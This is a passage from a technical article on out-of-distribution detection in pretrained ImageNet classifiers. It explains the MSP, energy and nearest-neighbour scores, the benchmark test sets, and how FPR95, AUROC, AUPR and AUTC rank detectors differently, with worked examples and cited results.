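# Out-of-distribution detection in pretrained vision models: nearest-neighbour, density and trajectory scores, and how FPR95 and AUROC judge them

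## The task, the networks and the test images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data on which a model was trained. In computer vision the model is usually an image classifier, a network that assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, and the detector flags pictures that belong to none of those classes. A classifier in use will eventually receive such pictures. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier can assign them to a known class with high confidence, so its ordinary output may not reveal the problem.

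Large-scale research on out-of-distribution detection generally uses ImageNet-1k, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly animals and man-made objects. It has about 1.2 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. Images of the 1,000 classes are in-distribution (ID), and tests usually use the validation photographs as the ID examples.

### What a detector adds to a classifier

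An ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 numbers, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function converts them into positive values that add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest value. It has no output for "none of these", so it still gives a photograph of a dandelion, which is not an ImageNet class, a label such as daisy.

A detector adds a second decision. It computes a score S(x) for the image x and compares it with a threshold γ:

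$$
G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{accept as ID} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\gamma\\ \text{reject as OOD} & \text{if } S(x)<\gamma\end{cases}
$$

*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) uses this form and sets the threshold γ so that a high share of ID images, for example 95%, pass, which means that only ID images are needed to set it. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the successor to the 2022 benchmark, a high score means OOD instead. Changing the sign of the score converts one convention to the other.

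Zhang and colleagues also express the aim as minimising the open space risk, which is the share of the probability mass accepted by a detector that comes from the OOD distribution. A detector could push this risk towards zero by rejecting nearly everything, but the classifier would then have almost no images to classify. Fixing the share of ID images that the detector must accept prevents this.

An image is ID if its true class is on the list and OOD if it is not. Zhang and colleagues formalise this using distributions over pairs of an image and its label. They call a distribution OOD when nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none. Because the label is part of the pair, a new class meets this condition automatically, however closely its images resemble those of a known class. An unlisted dog breed, for example, is OOD even if few people could tell it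 from a listed one. The detector receives only the pixels, so the difference it has to find may be very small.

A semantic shift is a change in what the image shows. A covariate shift changes how a known class looks, through blur, drawing style or a new camera. A blurry dog is still a dog, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept it. The standard test does not measure whether a detector would, because it contains no deliberately altered ID images. Separate, harder benchmarks include such images and count them as ID. The standard test still involves covariate shift, because its OOD images come from other collections, with different cameras and framing. A detector can therefore score well by picking up those differences without recognising that the class is new.

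### The networks and their final features

Just before the logits, the network computes a vector h(x) that summarises the image. Papers call this vector the final feature or the penultimate feature. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, it has 2,048 entries. The last layer multiplies h(x) by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, which holds a constant for each class, to give the logits f(x) = Wh(x) + b. Nearest-neighbour and density scores usually use h(x) directly, while trajectory scores use a sequence of states, such as the features at successive layers.

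All of these can be post-hoc scores, which use a trained network without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues argue that such scores are practical because training a large network is expensive, whereas a post-hoc score can be added to an existing one and suits many architectures. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that post-hoc scores on a normally trained network gave the best results on ImageNet, although methods that change the training often did better on small data sets.

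Experimenters rarely train the network themselves. They download a checkpoint, one published set of weights, often from torchvision, PyTorch's model library. The torchvision ResNet-50 in the v1.5 benchmark classifies 76.18% of ID images correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tested two more accurate transformers, ViT-B/16 (81.14%) and Swin-T (81.59%), and saw no clear gain in OOD detection. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) reports that torchvision's newer "v2" weights classify ImageNet better than the "v1" weights for the same architecture but detect OOD images worse. A result for "ResNet-50" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also names the weights.

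### Two scores from the logits

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the softmax value of the predicted class:

$$
S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{f_j(x)}}
$$

The maximum softmax probability ranges from 0.001, when all 1,000 logits are equal, to 1. The idea is that a network should be less sure of its answer on an image of something it never learned.

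The energy score keeps only the denominator and takes its logarithm:

$$
S_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{f_j(x)}
$$

The energy is the negative of this score, so ID images should have low energy and a high score. The largest terms dominate the sum, and the score lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log 1000 (about 6.9).

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 5, 2 and 1. Its MSP is 0.94 and its energy score is 5.07. Subtracting 4 from each logit leaves the MSP at 0.94, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, but lowers the energy score to 1.07. The two scores are related by log MSP = largest logit − energy score. MSP measures only how far the winning class stands above the rest, while the energy score also depends on how high the logits are overall, so it can separate two images with the same MSP.

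### The four test sets of Huang and Li

Before 2021, researchers tested most detectors on MNIST and CIFAR, which have few classes and images only 28 or 32 pixels wide. Huang and Li doubted that the results would carry over. They trained a ResNetv2-101 on random subsets of ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class, and scored test images with MSP. At the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images that passed rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. When they instead fixed the total number of training images at 35,000, so that each class had fewer images as the number of classes grew, performance worsened even faster.

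To test detectors at this scale they assembled four OOD sets from existing collections:

- **iNaturalist** is a collection of 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 plant and animal species. Huang and Li picked 110 plant classes by hand that ImageNet lacks, among them the dandelion, the raspberry and several cacti, and drew 10,000 images from them at random.
- **SUN** is a database of scenes. Since some of its categories coincide with ImageNet classes, they chose 50 that do not, mostly natural ones such as forests, icebergs and marshes, and again drew 10,000 images.
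- **Places** is a second scene collection with similar coverage. The recipe was the same: 50 hand-picked categories, 10,000 images.
- **Textures** consists of 5,640 pictures of patterned surfaces. They used all of it.

The images in these sets were selected by category. "Pond" is not an ImageNet class, but a photograph of a pond may well contain a duck or another animal from the 1,000 classes.

Papers often call the two scene sets SUN397 and Places365, after the collections they come from, and this causes confusion. The full SUN database has 397 categories and 130,519 images by Huang and Li's count, including those that overlap with ImageNet. Places365 has 365 categories, and Yang and colleagues put its test set at 36,500 images. Results on "Places365" are not comparable between Yang and colleagues' CIFAR benchmarks, which use that test set minus 1,305 images that show CIFAR classes, and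 ImageNet papers that follow Huang and Li, which use 10,000 images from 50 categories.

The category lists in the supplement to *MOS* also show how narrow the benchmark is. Thirty-eight names, from badlands to wheat field, appear on both scene lists, so an average over the four sets gives half its weight to much the same outdoor scenery. ImageNet consists mostly of animals and man-made things, but none of the 210 selected categories is an animal, a vehicle or a household object. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a detector can tell a new kind of animal from the known ones.

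Huang and Li used a BiT-S network, a ResNetv2-101 pretrained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer. Averaged over the four sets, 76.96% of OOD images passed as in-distribution under MSP and 71.03% under energy. Energy did better on the scenes (65.33% on SUN, against 79.98% for MSP) and slightly worse on iNaturalist.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 splits

Zhang and colleagues divide their OOD sets into near OOD, which should be hard to detect, and far OOD, which should be easier. For ImageNet-1k they use 45,000 of the validation photographs as ID test images and keep the other 5,000 for tuning. They also set aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which was curated from the Open Images collection, for tuning, because some earlier authors had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they reported results for.

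| Test set | Huang and Li | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 images | far OOD, 10,000 images |
| Textures | 5,640 images | far OOD, 5,160 images |
| SUN | 10,000 images | absent |
| Places | 10,000 images | absent |
| OpenImage-O | absent | far OOD, 15,869 images |
| SSB-hard | absent | near OOD, 49,000 images |
| NINCO | absent | near OOD, 5,879 images |

SSB-hard covers 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k. Its images share a source with the ID images, which keeps covariate shift low, so a detector must rely mostly on differences in class. NINCO is a smaller, hand-checked set.

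ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that similarity of meaning is hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far OOD by how well existing detectors did on them. Near OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet by construction. The labels have also changed since the 2022 version, in which Yang and colleagues counted only Textures and two sets of digit images, and not iNaturalist, as far OOD for ImageNet.

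The 2022 list for ImageNet already lacked SUN and Places, and Zhang and colleagues give no reason for omitting them where they describe the new far-OOD group. The closest thing to a reason is in the preprint. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares full test sets with small subsets that other researchers had verified as free of ID objects. With a 200-class portion of ImageNet as ID, the AUROC of MSP (the chance that a random ID image outscores a random OOD one) was 2.22 percentage points higher on the clean Places images than on the full set, and 0.09 points higher on the clean iNaturalist images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues take such differences as support for their choice of sets. However, the clean Places subset has only 153 images, and the comparison does not include SUN.

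Two methods can swap ranks from one benchmark to another. Huang and Li built their four sets to test their own method, also called MOS, which sorts the classes into eight broad groups and trains the network to predict "others" in every group where an image does not belong. On their benchmark, MOS beat MSP, with an average AUROC of 90.11% against 79.29%. On v1.5, with a ResNet-50, MSP beat MOS, with 76.02% against 72.85% on near OOD and 85.23% against 82.75% on far OOD. Both the network and the test images changed, so these results do not show which change caused the reversal.

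### One image from pixels to verdict

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how MSP on a ResNet-50 treats the dandelions in iNaturalist. She first runs the 45,000 ID test images through the network and computes the MSP of each. She then sets the threshold γ to the value that 95% of these scores reach or exceed, say 0.25, which leaves 2,250 ID images below it.

Next, she shrinks and crops a photograph of a dandelion to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. (Huang and Li used larger images, 480 by 480.) The layers reduce these numbers to the 2,048 entries of the final feature, and the last layer turns the feature into 1,000 logits. The largest logit is for "daisy", and the softmax converts it to 0.62. Since 0.62 is above 0.25, the detector accepts the photograph as ID, and the system reports a daisy. Accepting the photograph and labelling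 it a daisy are both errors, but an OOD test counts only the first.

For the energy score, she would reuse the logits and set a new threshold from the scores of the same 45,000 images. If that threshold were 10.4 and the dandelion scored 9.1, the detector would reject it. She then scores the other 9,999 iNaturalist images the same way and counts how many the detector accepts.

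## What FPR95 and AUROC measure and what they leave out

Most papers summarise a detector's scores on ID and OOD test images with two numbers. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. Both depend only on the order of the scores, so any change that keeps the order, such as doubling every score, leaves them the same.

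### FPR95 and the ROC curve

For a threshold γ, define two rates:

$$
\text{TPR}(\gamma)=\text{share of ID images with } S(x)\ge\gamma,\qquad
\text{FPR}(\gamma)=\text{share of OOD images with } S(x)\ge\gamma
$$

TPR stands for true positive rate and FPR for false positive rate. ID is the positive class, so an OOD image that the detector accepts is a false positive. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. FPR95 is the FPR at the highest threshold that keeps TPR at or above 95%. A perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0%, and one that assigns scores at random has an FPR95 of about 95%.

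Liang, Li and Srikant used this definition in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, a refinement of MSP that divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the pixels before scoring. They tested it on a DenseNet trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With crops from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD images, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, which means it let through about 4 OOD images in 100, compared with about 35 for MSP.

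Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up at each ID score and right at each OOD score. FPR95 is the FPR at which the curve first reaches a TPR of 0.95. It therefore depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, because they determine where the threshold falls.

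### AUROC as a probability over pairs

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. Suppose there are n ID images with scores s₁, …, sₙ and m OOD images with scores t₁, …, tₘ, all different. Every OOD image moves the curve to the right by 1/m and so adds a column of that width to the area. The height of the column is the share of ID images that the detector has already accepted, which are those that score higher than this OOD image. Adding up the columns gives

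$$
\text{AUROC}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\#\{i: s_i>t_j\}}{n}=\frac{\#\{(i,j): s_i>t_j\}}{nm}
$$

The area is the share of all ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. When an ID image and an OOD image tie, the curve moves diagonally and cuts a small rectangle in half, which is why a tie earns half a pair. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the same definition for whole distributions:

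$$
\text{AUROC}=\Pr\{S(x_{\text{in}})>S(x_{\text{out}})\}+\tfrac12\Pr\{S(x_{\text{in}})=S(x_{\text{out}})\}
$$

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Papers often multiply the value by 100.

All pairs have the same weight, including those that matter only at thresholds nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of the ID images. For this reason AUROC and FPR95 constrain each other only loosely. If FPR95 equals f, the curve can be no higher than 0.95 to the left of f and no lower than 0.95 to the right of it, so

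$$
0.95\,(1-f)\;\le\;\text{AUROC}\;\le\;1-0.05f
$$

With an FPR95 of 30%, AUROC can be anywhere from 0.665 to 0.985. An AUROC of 0.90 can occur with any FPR95 from about 5% to 100%.

### Two detectors that the measures rank differently

A test with 20 ID images and 10 OOD images has 200 ID-OOD pairs. Detector A scores all ten OOD images above the two lowest-scoring ID images and below the other 18. This puts 180 of the 200 pairs in the right order, so AUROC is 0.90. To accept 95% of the ID images, the detector must accept 19 of them, so the threshold must be the second-lowest ID score. All ten OOD images score above that threshold, so FPR95 is 100%.

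Detector B scores seven OOD images below every ID image and the other three above every ID image. It therefore ranks 140 of the 200 ID-OOD pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.70. The threshold that accepts 19 ID images also accepts only the three high-scoring OOD images, so FPR95 is 30%. B is worse than A on AUROC but better on FPR95.

Liang and colleagues report a real case resembling detector A. They scored images with MSP on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. AUROC was 84.3% when the OOD images were random Gaussian noise and 82.0% when they were crops from Tiny ImageNet, so by this measure the noise was slightly easier to detect. But FPR95 was 99.2% for the noise and 66.6% for the crops. Nearly all the noise images must have scored above the bottom 5% of the ID images but below most of the rest. On an ImageNet network, the two measures also rank the nearest-neighbour and energy scores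 in opposite orders.

### The reversed convention

Some authors call OOD the positive class, since the detector's job is to find OOD images. "FPR at 95% TPR" then becomes the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD images means catching all ten. Detector A can do this while rejecting only the two lowest-scoring ID images, so its reversed FPR95 is 10%. Detector B has to set its threshold above the three highest OOD scores, where it rejects every ID image, so its reversed FPR95 is 100%. This reverses the ranking that ordinary FPR95 gave the two detectors.

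The ordinary measure allows 5% false alarms (ID images that the detector rejects) and counts the misses (OOD images that it accepts). The reversed measure allows 5% misses and counts the false alarms. On the ROC curve defined above, the reversed measure is the vertical distance from the curve to the top of the plot at a horizontal position of 0.05. The two values come from different points on the curve, so a researcher can't calculate one from the other and needs the individual scores to get both. The reversed measure also requires OOD images to set the threshold, and someone about to deploy a detector may have none that resemble those it will receive.

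AUROC is the same under both conventions. Swapping the labels and changing the sign of the score leaves every correctly ordered pair correctly ordered.

Zhang and colleagues state in the v1.5 paper that they treat OOD images as positive and ID images as negative. By that definition, their benchmark's FPR@95 is the reversed measure. Wang and Xiao, who use the v1.5 data splits, explicitly report the ID rejection rate at 95% OOD recall, following their evaluation code. Liang and colleagues count ID as positive, as does the Python library detectors, and Huang and Li likewise fix the share of ID images that pass. If the network and test images match, FPR95 values can be compared among papers that follow Huang and Li, or between the v1.5 benchmark and Wang and Xiao. Comparing FPR95 values across these two groups would compare missed OOD images with wrongly rejected ID images. AUROC values can be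 compared across the groups if the network and images match.

### AUPR

Many papers add a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of the detector's positive calls that are correct. Liang and colleagues report AUPR-In, with ID as the positive class, and AUPR-Out, with OOD as the positive class.

AUPR-Out averages the precision at each OOD image, counting up from the lowest score. For detector A, two ID images come first, so precision is 1/3 at the first OOD image, 2/4 at the second and 10/12 at the tenth. The average of the ten values is 0.68. For detector B, precision is 1 at each of the first seven OOD images and falls to about 0.3 at the last three, for an average of 0.79.

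| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| FPR95 | 100% | 30% | B |
| FPR95, reversed convention | 10% | 100% | A |
| AUPR-In | 0.97 | 0.71 | A |
| AUPR-Out | 0.68 | 0.79 | B |

The Gaussian-noise case follows the same pattern. AUPR-In was higher for the noise than for the crops (90.2% against 83.3%), which matches the ranking by AUROC, while AUPR-Out was lower (70.9% against 80.2%), which matches the ranking by FPR95.

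Unlike the other measures, AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test. Random scores give an AUPR-Out about equal to that proportion. In the v1.5 benchmark, it is 52% for SSB-hard but 10% for the much smaller Textures set, so an AUPR-Out of 60% would be poor on SSB-hard but good on Textures.

### What happens when OOD images are rare

FPR95 and AUROC do not depend on the proportion of OOD images, so they are easier to compare between test sets, but neither indicates what fraction of flagged images will be OOD. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 30%. It flags 70 of the 100 OOD images and 5% of the 9,900 ID images, or 495. Only about 12% of the 565 flagged images are OOD. If half of the inputs were OOD, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 3,500 OOD images and 250 ID images, and 93% of the flagged images would be OOD.

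For half of the alarms to be right at the 1% rate, the detector would have to catch 70 OOD images while flagging no more than 70 of the 9,900 ID images. That means accepting 99.3% of ID images, and a published FPR95 doesn't show how many OOD images the detector would miss at that threshold. The full ROC curve would show this, but papers seldom print it.

### The cost of errors

Whether a user should prefer detector A or B depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let π be the share of OOD images among the inputs, c_miss the cost of accepting an OOD image and c_false the cost of rejecting an ID image. The expected cost per input is

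$$
\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,\text{FPR}(\gamma)+(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{false}}\,\bigl(1-\text{TPR}(\gamma)\bigr)
$$

If 1% of 10,000 inputs are again OOD, detector A catches all 100 OOD images and raises 990 false alarms when its threshold is just above the OOD scores. Detector B, with its threshold just below the lowest ID score, misses 30 OOD images and raises no false alarms. B is better as long as a miss is less than 33 times as bad as a false alarm (990 divided by 30), and beyond that A is better. A's other sensible setting, accepting everything, is always worse than B because it misses all 100 OOD images. If half of the inputs were OOD, the break-even ratio would drop from 33 to one third, and A would be better if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad.

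Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", which is the formula above with both costs set to 1, equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and the threshold fixed at 95% TPR. This equals half the FPR95 plus 2.5 percentage points, so it adds no information to FPR95. The code in the detectors library instead has a parameter for the share of positive images and can search for the threshold with the lowest error. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the lowest error is 5% for A and 15% for B. When 99% of the images are ID, the order reverses, with 1% for A and 0.3% for B.

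FPR95 and AUROC also do not account for whether the classifier labels an ID image correctly. The ResNet-50 in the v1.5 benchmark mislabels about 24% of its ID images. When a detector rejects one of these, both measures count the rejection as a mistake, although it spares the user a wrong label. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat detecting such images as a separate task, misclassification detection. For the related field of anomaly detection, they list practical criteria beyond the standard measures, including the economic cost of errors, the delay before an alarm and the computing power required. Computing power also matters on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues timed their methods on batches of 200 images and found that several, including the nearest-neighbour score, could take orders of magnitude longer than a plain pass through the network.

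### Whether a threshold survives deployment

In a benchmark, the experimenter sets the FPR95 threshold on the same ID images used in the test. A user has to set the threshold beforehand, and it may not accept about 95% of later ID images. Suppose a new camera lowers every score, ID and OOD alike, by the same amount. The images keep the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, and neither does FPR95 if the experimenter recomputes the threshold. But the user's old threshold now rejects more ID images. If it rejected 15% instead of 5%, the 9,900 ID images in the example would produce 1,485 false alarms instead of 495.

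Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* that the usual measures reduce OOD detection to binary classification and take too little account of the threshold. Two detectors that rank every ID image above every OOD image both have an AUROC of 1, even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups' scores and the other almost none. With a narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors.

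They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), which penalises poor separation. It requires scores between 0 and 1. At every threshold t in that range it takes the share of OOD images that the detector accepts and the share of ID images that it rejects, and then averages the two over all thresholds:

$$
\text{AUTC}=\frac12\left[\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt+\int_0^1\bigl(1-\text{TPR}(t)\bigr)\,dt\right]
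$$

A lower value is better. The formula simplifies, because for scores between 0 and 1 the integral of "share of images that score at least t" is the average score. The first integral is therefore the average OOD score, and the second is 1 minus the average ID score:

$$
\text{AUTC}=\tfrac12\bigl[1-(\text{average ID score}-\text{average OOD score})\bigr]
$$

So AUTC measures how far apart the two average scores are. It can't be computed for detectors A and B, because the example gives only the order of the images.

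The main objection to AUTC is that it depends on how the scores are scaled. MSP already lies between 0 and 1, but energy scores and distances do not, so they have to be converted. In the Python library pytorch-ood, *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* subtracts the smallest score, divides by the range and then uses 1,000 thresholds. Other conversions would be just as legitimate and give different results. Suppose four ID images have energy scores of 16, 16, 16 and 20, and four OOD images have 10, 12, 14 and 14. Rescaling by the smallest and largest values gives an AUTC of 0.275. Taking the exponential of each score before rescaling, which turns the energy score back into the softmax denominator, raises AUTC to 0.369, although both versions put the eight images in the same order, with an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0%.

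Images with extreme scores can also distort it. The smallest and largest scores set the scale, so in a large test, one image that doubles the range roughly halves the gap between the averages. AUROC and FPR95 would hardly change.

There is also a good reason to ignore the size of the gap. If a user applies the same order-preserving transformation to the scores and the threshold, the detector makes the same decisions. A measure that changes under such a transformation reflects a difference that doesn't matter in use, as long as the scores do not drift. Ranking measures avoid this problem, and they let researchers compare a probability, an energy and a distance without converting them to a common unit. Wang and Xiao still report AUROC and FPR95.

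Humblot-Renaux and colleagues are right that scores may shift, but AUTC doesn't necessarily reflect this. If every score falls by the same amount, rescaling by the smallest and largest values cancels the change and leaves AUTC unchanged. A more direct check is to fix the threshold on one set of ID images, apply it to ID images from another camera or another year, and count how many the detector still accepts. This count needs no rescaling.

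### Sampling error

FPR95 is a proportion, so if the threshold were known exactly, its standard error would be √(f(1 − f)/m), where f is the FPR95 and m is the number of OOD images. For an FPR95 of 30%, this is 0.46 percentage points with the 10,000 iNaturalist images, 0.61 with the 5,640 Textures images and 3.7 with the clean Places subset of 153 images. The standard error of AUROC is at most √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the AUROC and n is the smaller of the in-distribution and OOD image counts. For an AUROC of 90% and n = 10,000, it is at most 0.3 percentage points.

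FPR95 also has error from its threshold, which is estimated from a sample of ID images. With 45,000 ID images, the share of all ID images that the threshold accepts has a standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points. But ROC curves are often nearly flat close to the top, where a small change in TPR comes with a much larger change in FPR. In the extreme case of detector A, moving the threshold to accept 19 of the 20 ID images instead of 18 raises the number of accepted OOD images from zero to all ten.

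These formulas assume that the images are independent draws, but the 10,000 iNaturalist images come from only 110 plant classes, and photographs of one species resemble each other. The formulas therefore understate the uncertainty about how a detector handles unfamiliar plants in general.

Results also vary between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks per method on the smaller data sets and report the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 with near-OOD images, AUROC was 90.64 ± 0.20 for the nearest-neighbour score and 84.20 ± 2.40 for a density score based on the Mahalanobis distance. They give no standard deviations for ImageNet-1K, where MSP scored 0.13 points higher than energy in near-OOD AUROC on a single ResNet-50 checkpoint. That is little reason to expect MSP to score higher on another checkpoint.

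FPR95 tends to vary more between runs than AUROC. In a validation study of scores that follow an image's feature along a simulated path, Wang and Xiao report both measures for twelve combinations of data set and detector, with three runs each. The standard deviation of FPR95 (in the reversed convention) was larger than that of AUROC in all twelve, by a factor of 2 to 37. On CIFAR-10, one detector had an AUROC of 90.13 ± 0.19 and an FPR95 of 36.27 ± 7.10. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but a difference of two or three points in FPR95 would mean little here.

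Noise of this size can also make the measures appear to disagree. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class portion of ImageNet, moving the features five steps under the combined pull of several classes worsened AUROC from 88.09% to 86.73% but nominally improved FPR95 from 38.78% to 38.61%. The standard deviations on FPR95 are about 3 points, so a drop of 0.17 points is no evidence of an improvement.

### Averages over test sets

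Researchers usually average their results over several OOD sets, and the average depends on which sets they include and how they weight them. Zhang and colleagues average over the data sets in each group, so their near-OOD figure gives equal weight to SSB-hard and the much smaller NINCO. A single NINCO image therefore counts about eight times as much as an SSB-hard image. Pooling the images would give SSB-hard nearly all the weight. Both methods are valid, but they can produce different averages from identical scores. Mislabelled images also distort the results, because a detector's correct acceptance of an ID object in an OOD set counts as an error.

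The average of FPR95 over several OOD sets also means different things under the two conventions. Under the ordinary convention, the threshold depends only on the ID images, so it is the same for every OOD set, and the average is the share of OOD images that one detector would accept from an equal mixture of the sets. Under the reversed convention, the threshold depends on the OOD images and changes from set to set. The average is then not the false-alarm rate of any single detector, because a detector in use has only one threshold.

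### Tuning on the test sets

Many scores have settings that an experimenter must choose, and the choice can leak information about the test. ODIN has two, the constant that divides the logits and the size of the change to the pixels. For each OOD collection, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images, chose the settings with the lowest FPR95 on them and tested on the rest. The settings were therefore fitted to the same kind of OOD image that the detector was tested on. Liang and colleagues maintain that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant and support this with an experiment in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues count ODIN among the methods tuned on test OOD data, which they say leads to overoptimistic results.

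The measure used for tuning matters too. On the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with downsized Tiny ImageNet photographs as the OOD images, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 45.6% to 25.5%. AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%, and AUPR-In fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%. FPR95, which improved most, was the measure Liang and colleagues had used to choose the settings. Gains were more even on other OOD sets, so tuning explains at most part of the difference.

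In the v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues choose the settings by AUROC, using OOD images whose categories do not appear in the test sets. ODIN does much worse there than in its original study, where it beat MSP on both FPR95 and AUROC for every OOD set in the main comparison. On the v1.5 version of CIFAR-10, its AUROC is 82.87% on near OOD and 87.96% on far OOD, against 88.03% and 90.73% for MSP. On ImageNet-1K, it is 1.27 points behind MSP on near OOD and 4.24 points ahead on far OOD. The stricter tuning may explain some of the decline, but Zhang and colleagues also used different networks and left out the original study's resized images, whose visible artefacts, they argue, make detection trivial.

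## The nearest-neighbour score compared on a single network

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score measures how far an image's final feature lies from the features of the training images. A feature with few training features nearby suggests an image unlike those the network learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the score on ImageNet and compared it with other post-hoc scores on one ResNet-50. Because all the scores used the same weights, differences in their results come from the scores, not the network.

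### The algorithm

The method needs no fitted model of the features and, once the network is trained, no class labels. It has five steps:

1. Run every training image through the network, divide its final feature by its length (L2 normalisation) and store the result. For ImageNet-1k this gives a bank of about 1.2 million vectors with 2,048 entries each.
2. Compute the final feature h(x) of the test image and normalise it in the same way, z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖.
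3. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th distance, r_k(z). The score is its negative, so that a higher score means more ID-like:

$$
S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-r_k(z)
$$

5. Accept the image if the score reaches a threshold that 95% of ID images pass.

Normalised vectors have length 1, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle θ between them:

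$$
\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v=2-2\cos\theta
$$

Suppose the bank holds only three vectors, whose cosines with the test feature are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The squared distances are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, so the distances are 0.316, 0.447 and 0.894. The score is −0.447 with k = 2 and −0.894 with k = 3. The ID scores also drop when k rises from 2 to 3, so the experimenter has to set a new threshold.

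The distance shrinks as the cosine grows, so ranking images by their k-th highest cosine gives the same AUROC and FPR95 as ranking them by their k-th smallest distance. The entries of a ResNet's final feature are never negative, so no cosine is below 0 and no distance exceeds √2, or about 1.41.

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues chose k = 1,000 from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so k is nearly the size of a whole class. A few odd training images therefore can't make an OOD image look in-distribution, although they could with k = 1. Sun and colleagues also prove that the kNN rule matches an estimated Bayes classifier under certain assumptions about OOD features.

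### Results on the four test sets

The main comparison uses a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The network classifies 75.08% of ID images correctly. The OOD images are Huang and Li's four sets, and FPR95 follows the usual convention. Each table cell lists FPR95, then AUROC, both as percentages.

| Test set | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
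| iNaturalist | 54.99 / 87.74 | 47.66 / 89.66 | 55.72 / 89.95 | 97.00 / 52.65 | 59.77 / 85.89 |
| SUN | 70.83 / 80.86 | 60.15 / 84.59 | 59.26 / 85.89 | 98.50 / 42.41 | 68.88 / 80.08 |
| Places | 73.99 / 79.76 | 67.89 / 81.78 | 64.92 / 82.86 | 98.40 / 41.79 | 78.15 / 74.10 |
| Textures | 68.00 / 79.61 | 50.23 / 85.62 | 53.72 / 85.99 | 55.80 / 85.01 | 10.90 / 97.42 |
| Average | 66.95 / 81.99 | 56.48 / 85.41 | 58.41 / 86.17 | 87.43 / 55.47 | 54.68 / 84.37 |

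(The four kNN values for FPR95 actually average 54.43%, not the printed 54.68%. The ranking is the same either way.)

kNN has the lowest average FPR95 of the five scores, but only because of Textures, where it accepts 10.90% of the OOD images and energy accepts 53.72%. Over the other three sets, kNN averages 68.9%, which is worse than energy at 60.0% and even MSP, the simplest baseline, at 66.6%.

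Textures is also the reason kNN does better than energy overall in FPR95 but worse in AUROC. In FPR95, kNN is 43 points better than energy on Textures and a total of 27 points worse on the other sets. In AUROC, it is 11 points better on Textures and a total of 19 points worse on the others.

The averages give the four sets equal weight, although Textures is the smallest. If every image counted equally instead, the order would reverse, with an FPR95 of 59.7% for kNN and 59.0% for energy.

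The Mahalanobis score ranks scene photographs above in-distribution images more often than below them. Sun and colleagues attribute its weakness to the assumption that the features of each class form a Gaussian cluster. The features failed a normality test.

### Contrastive training

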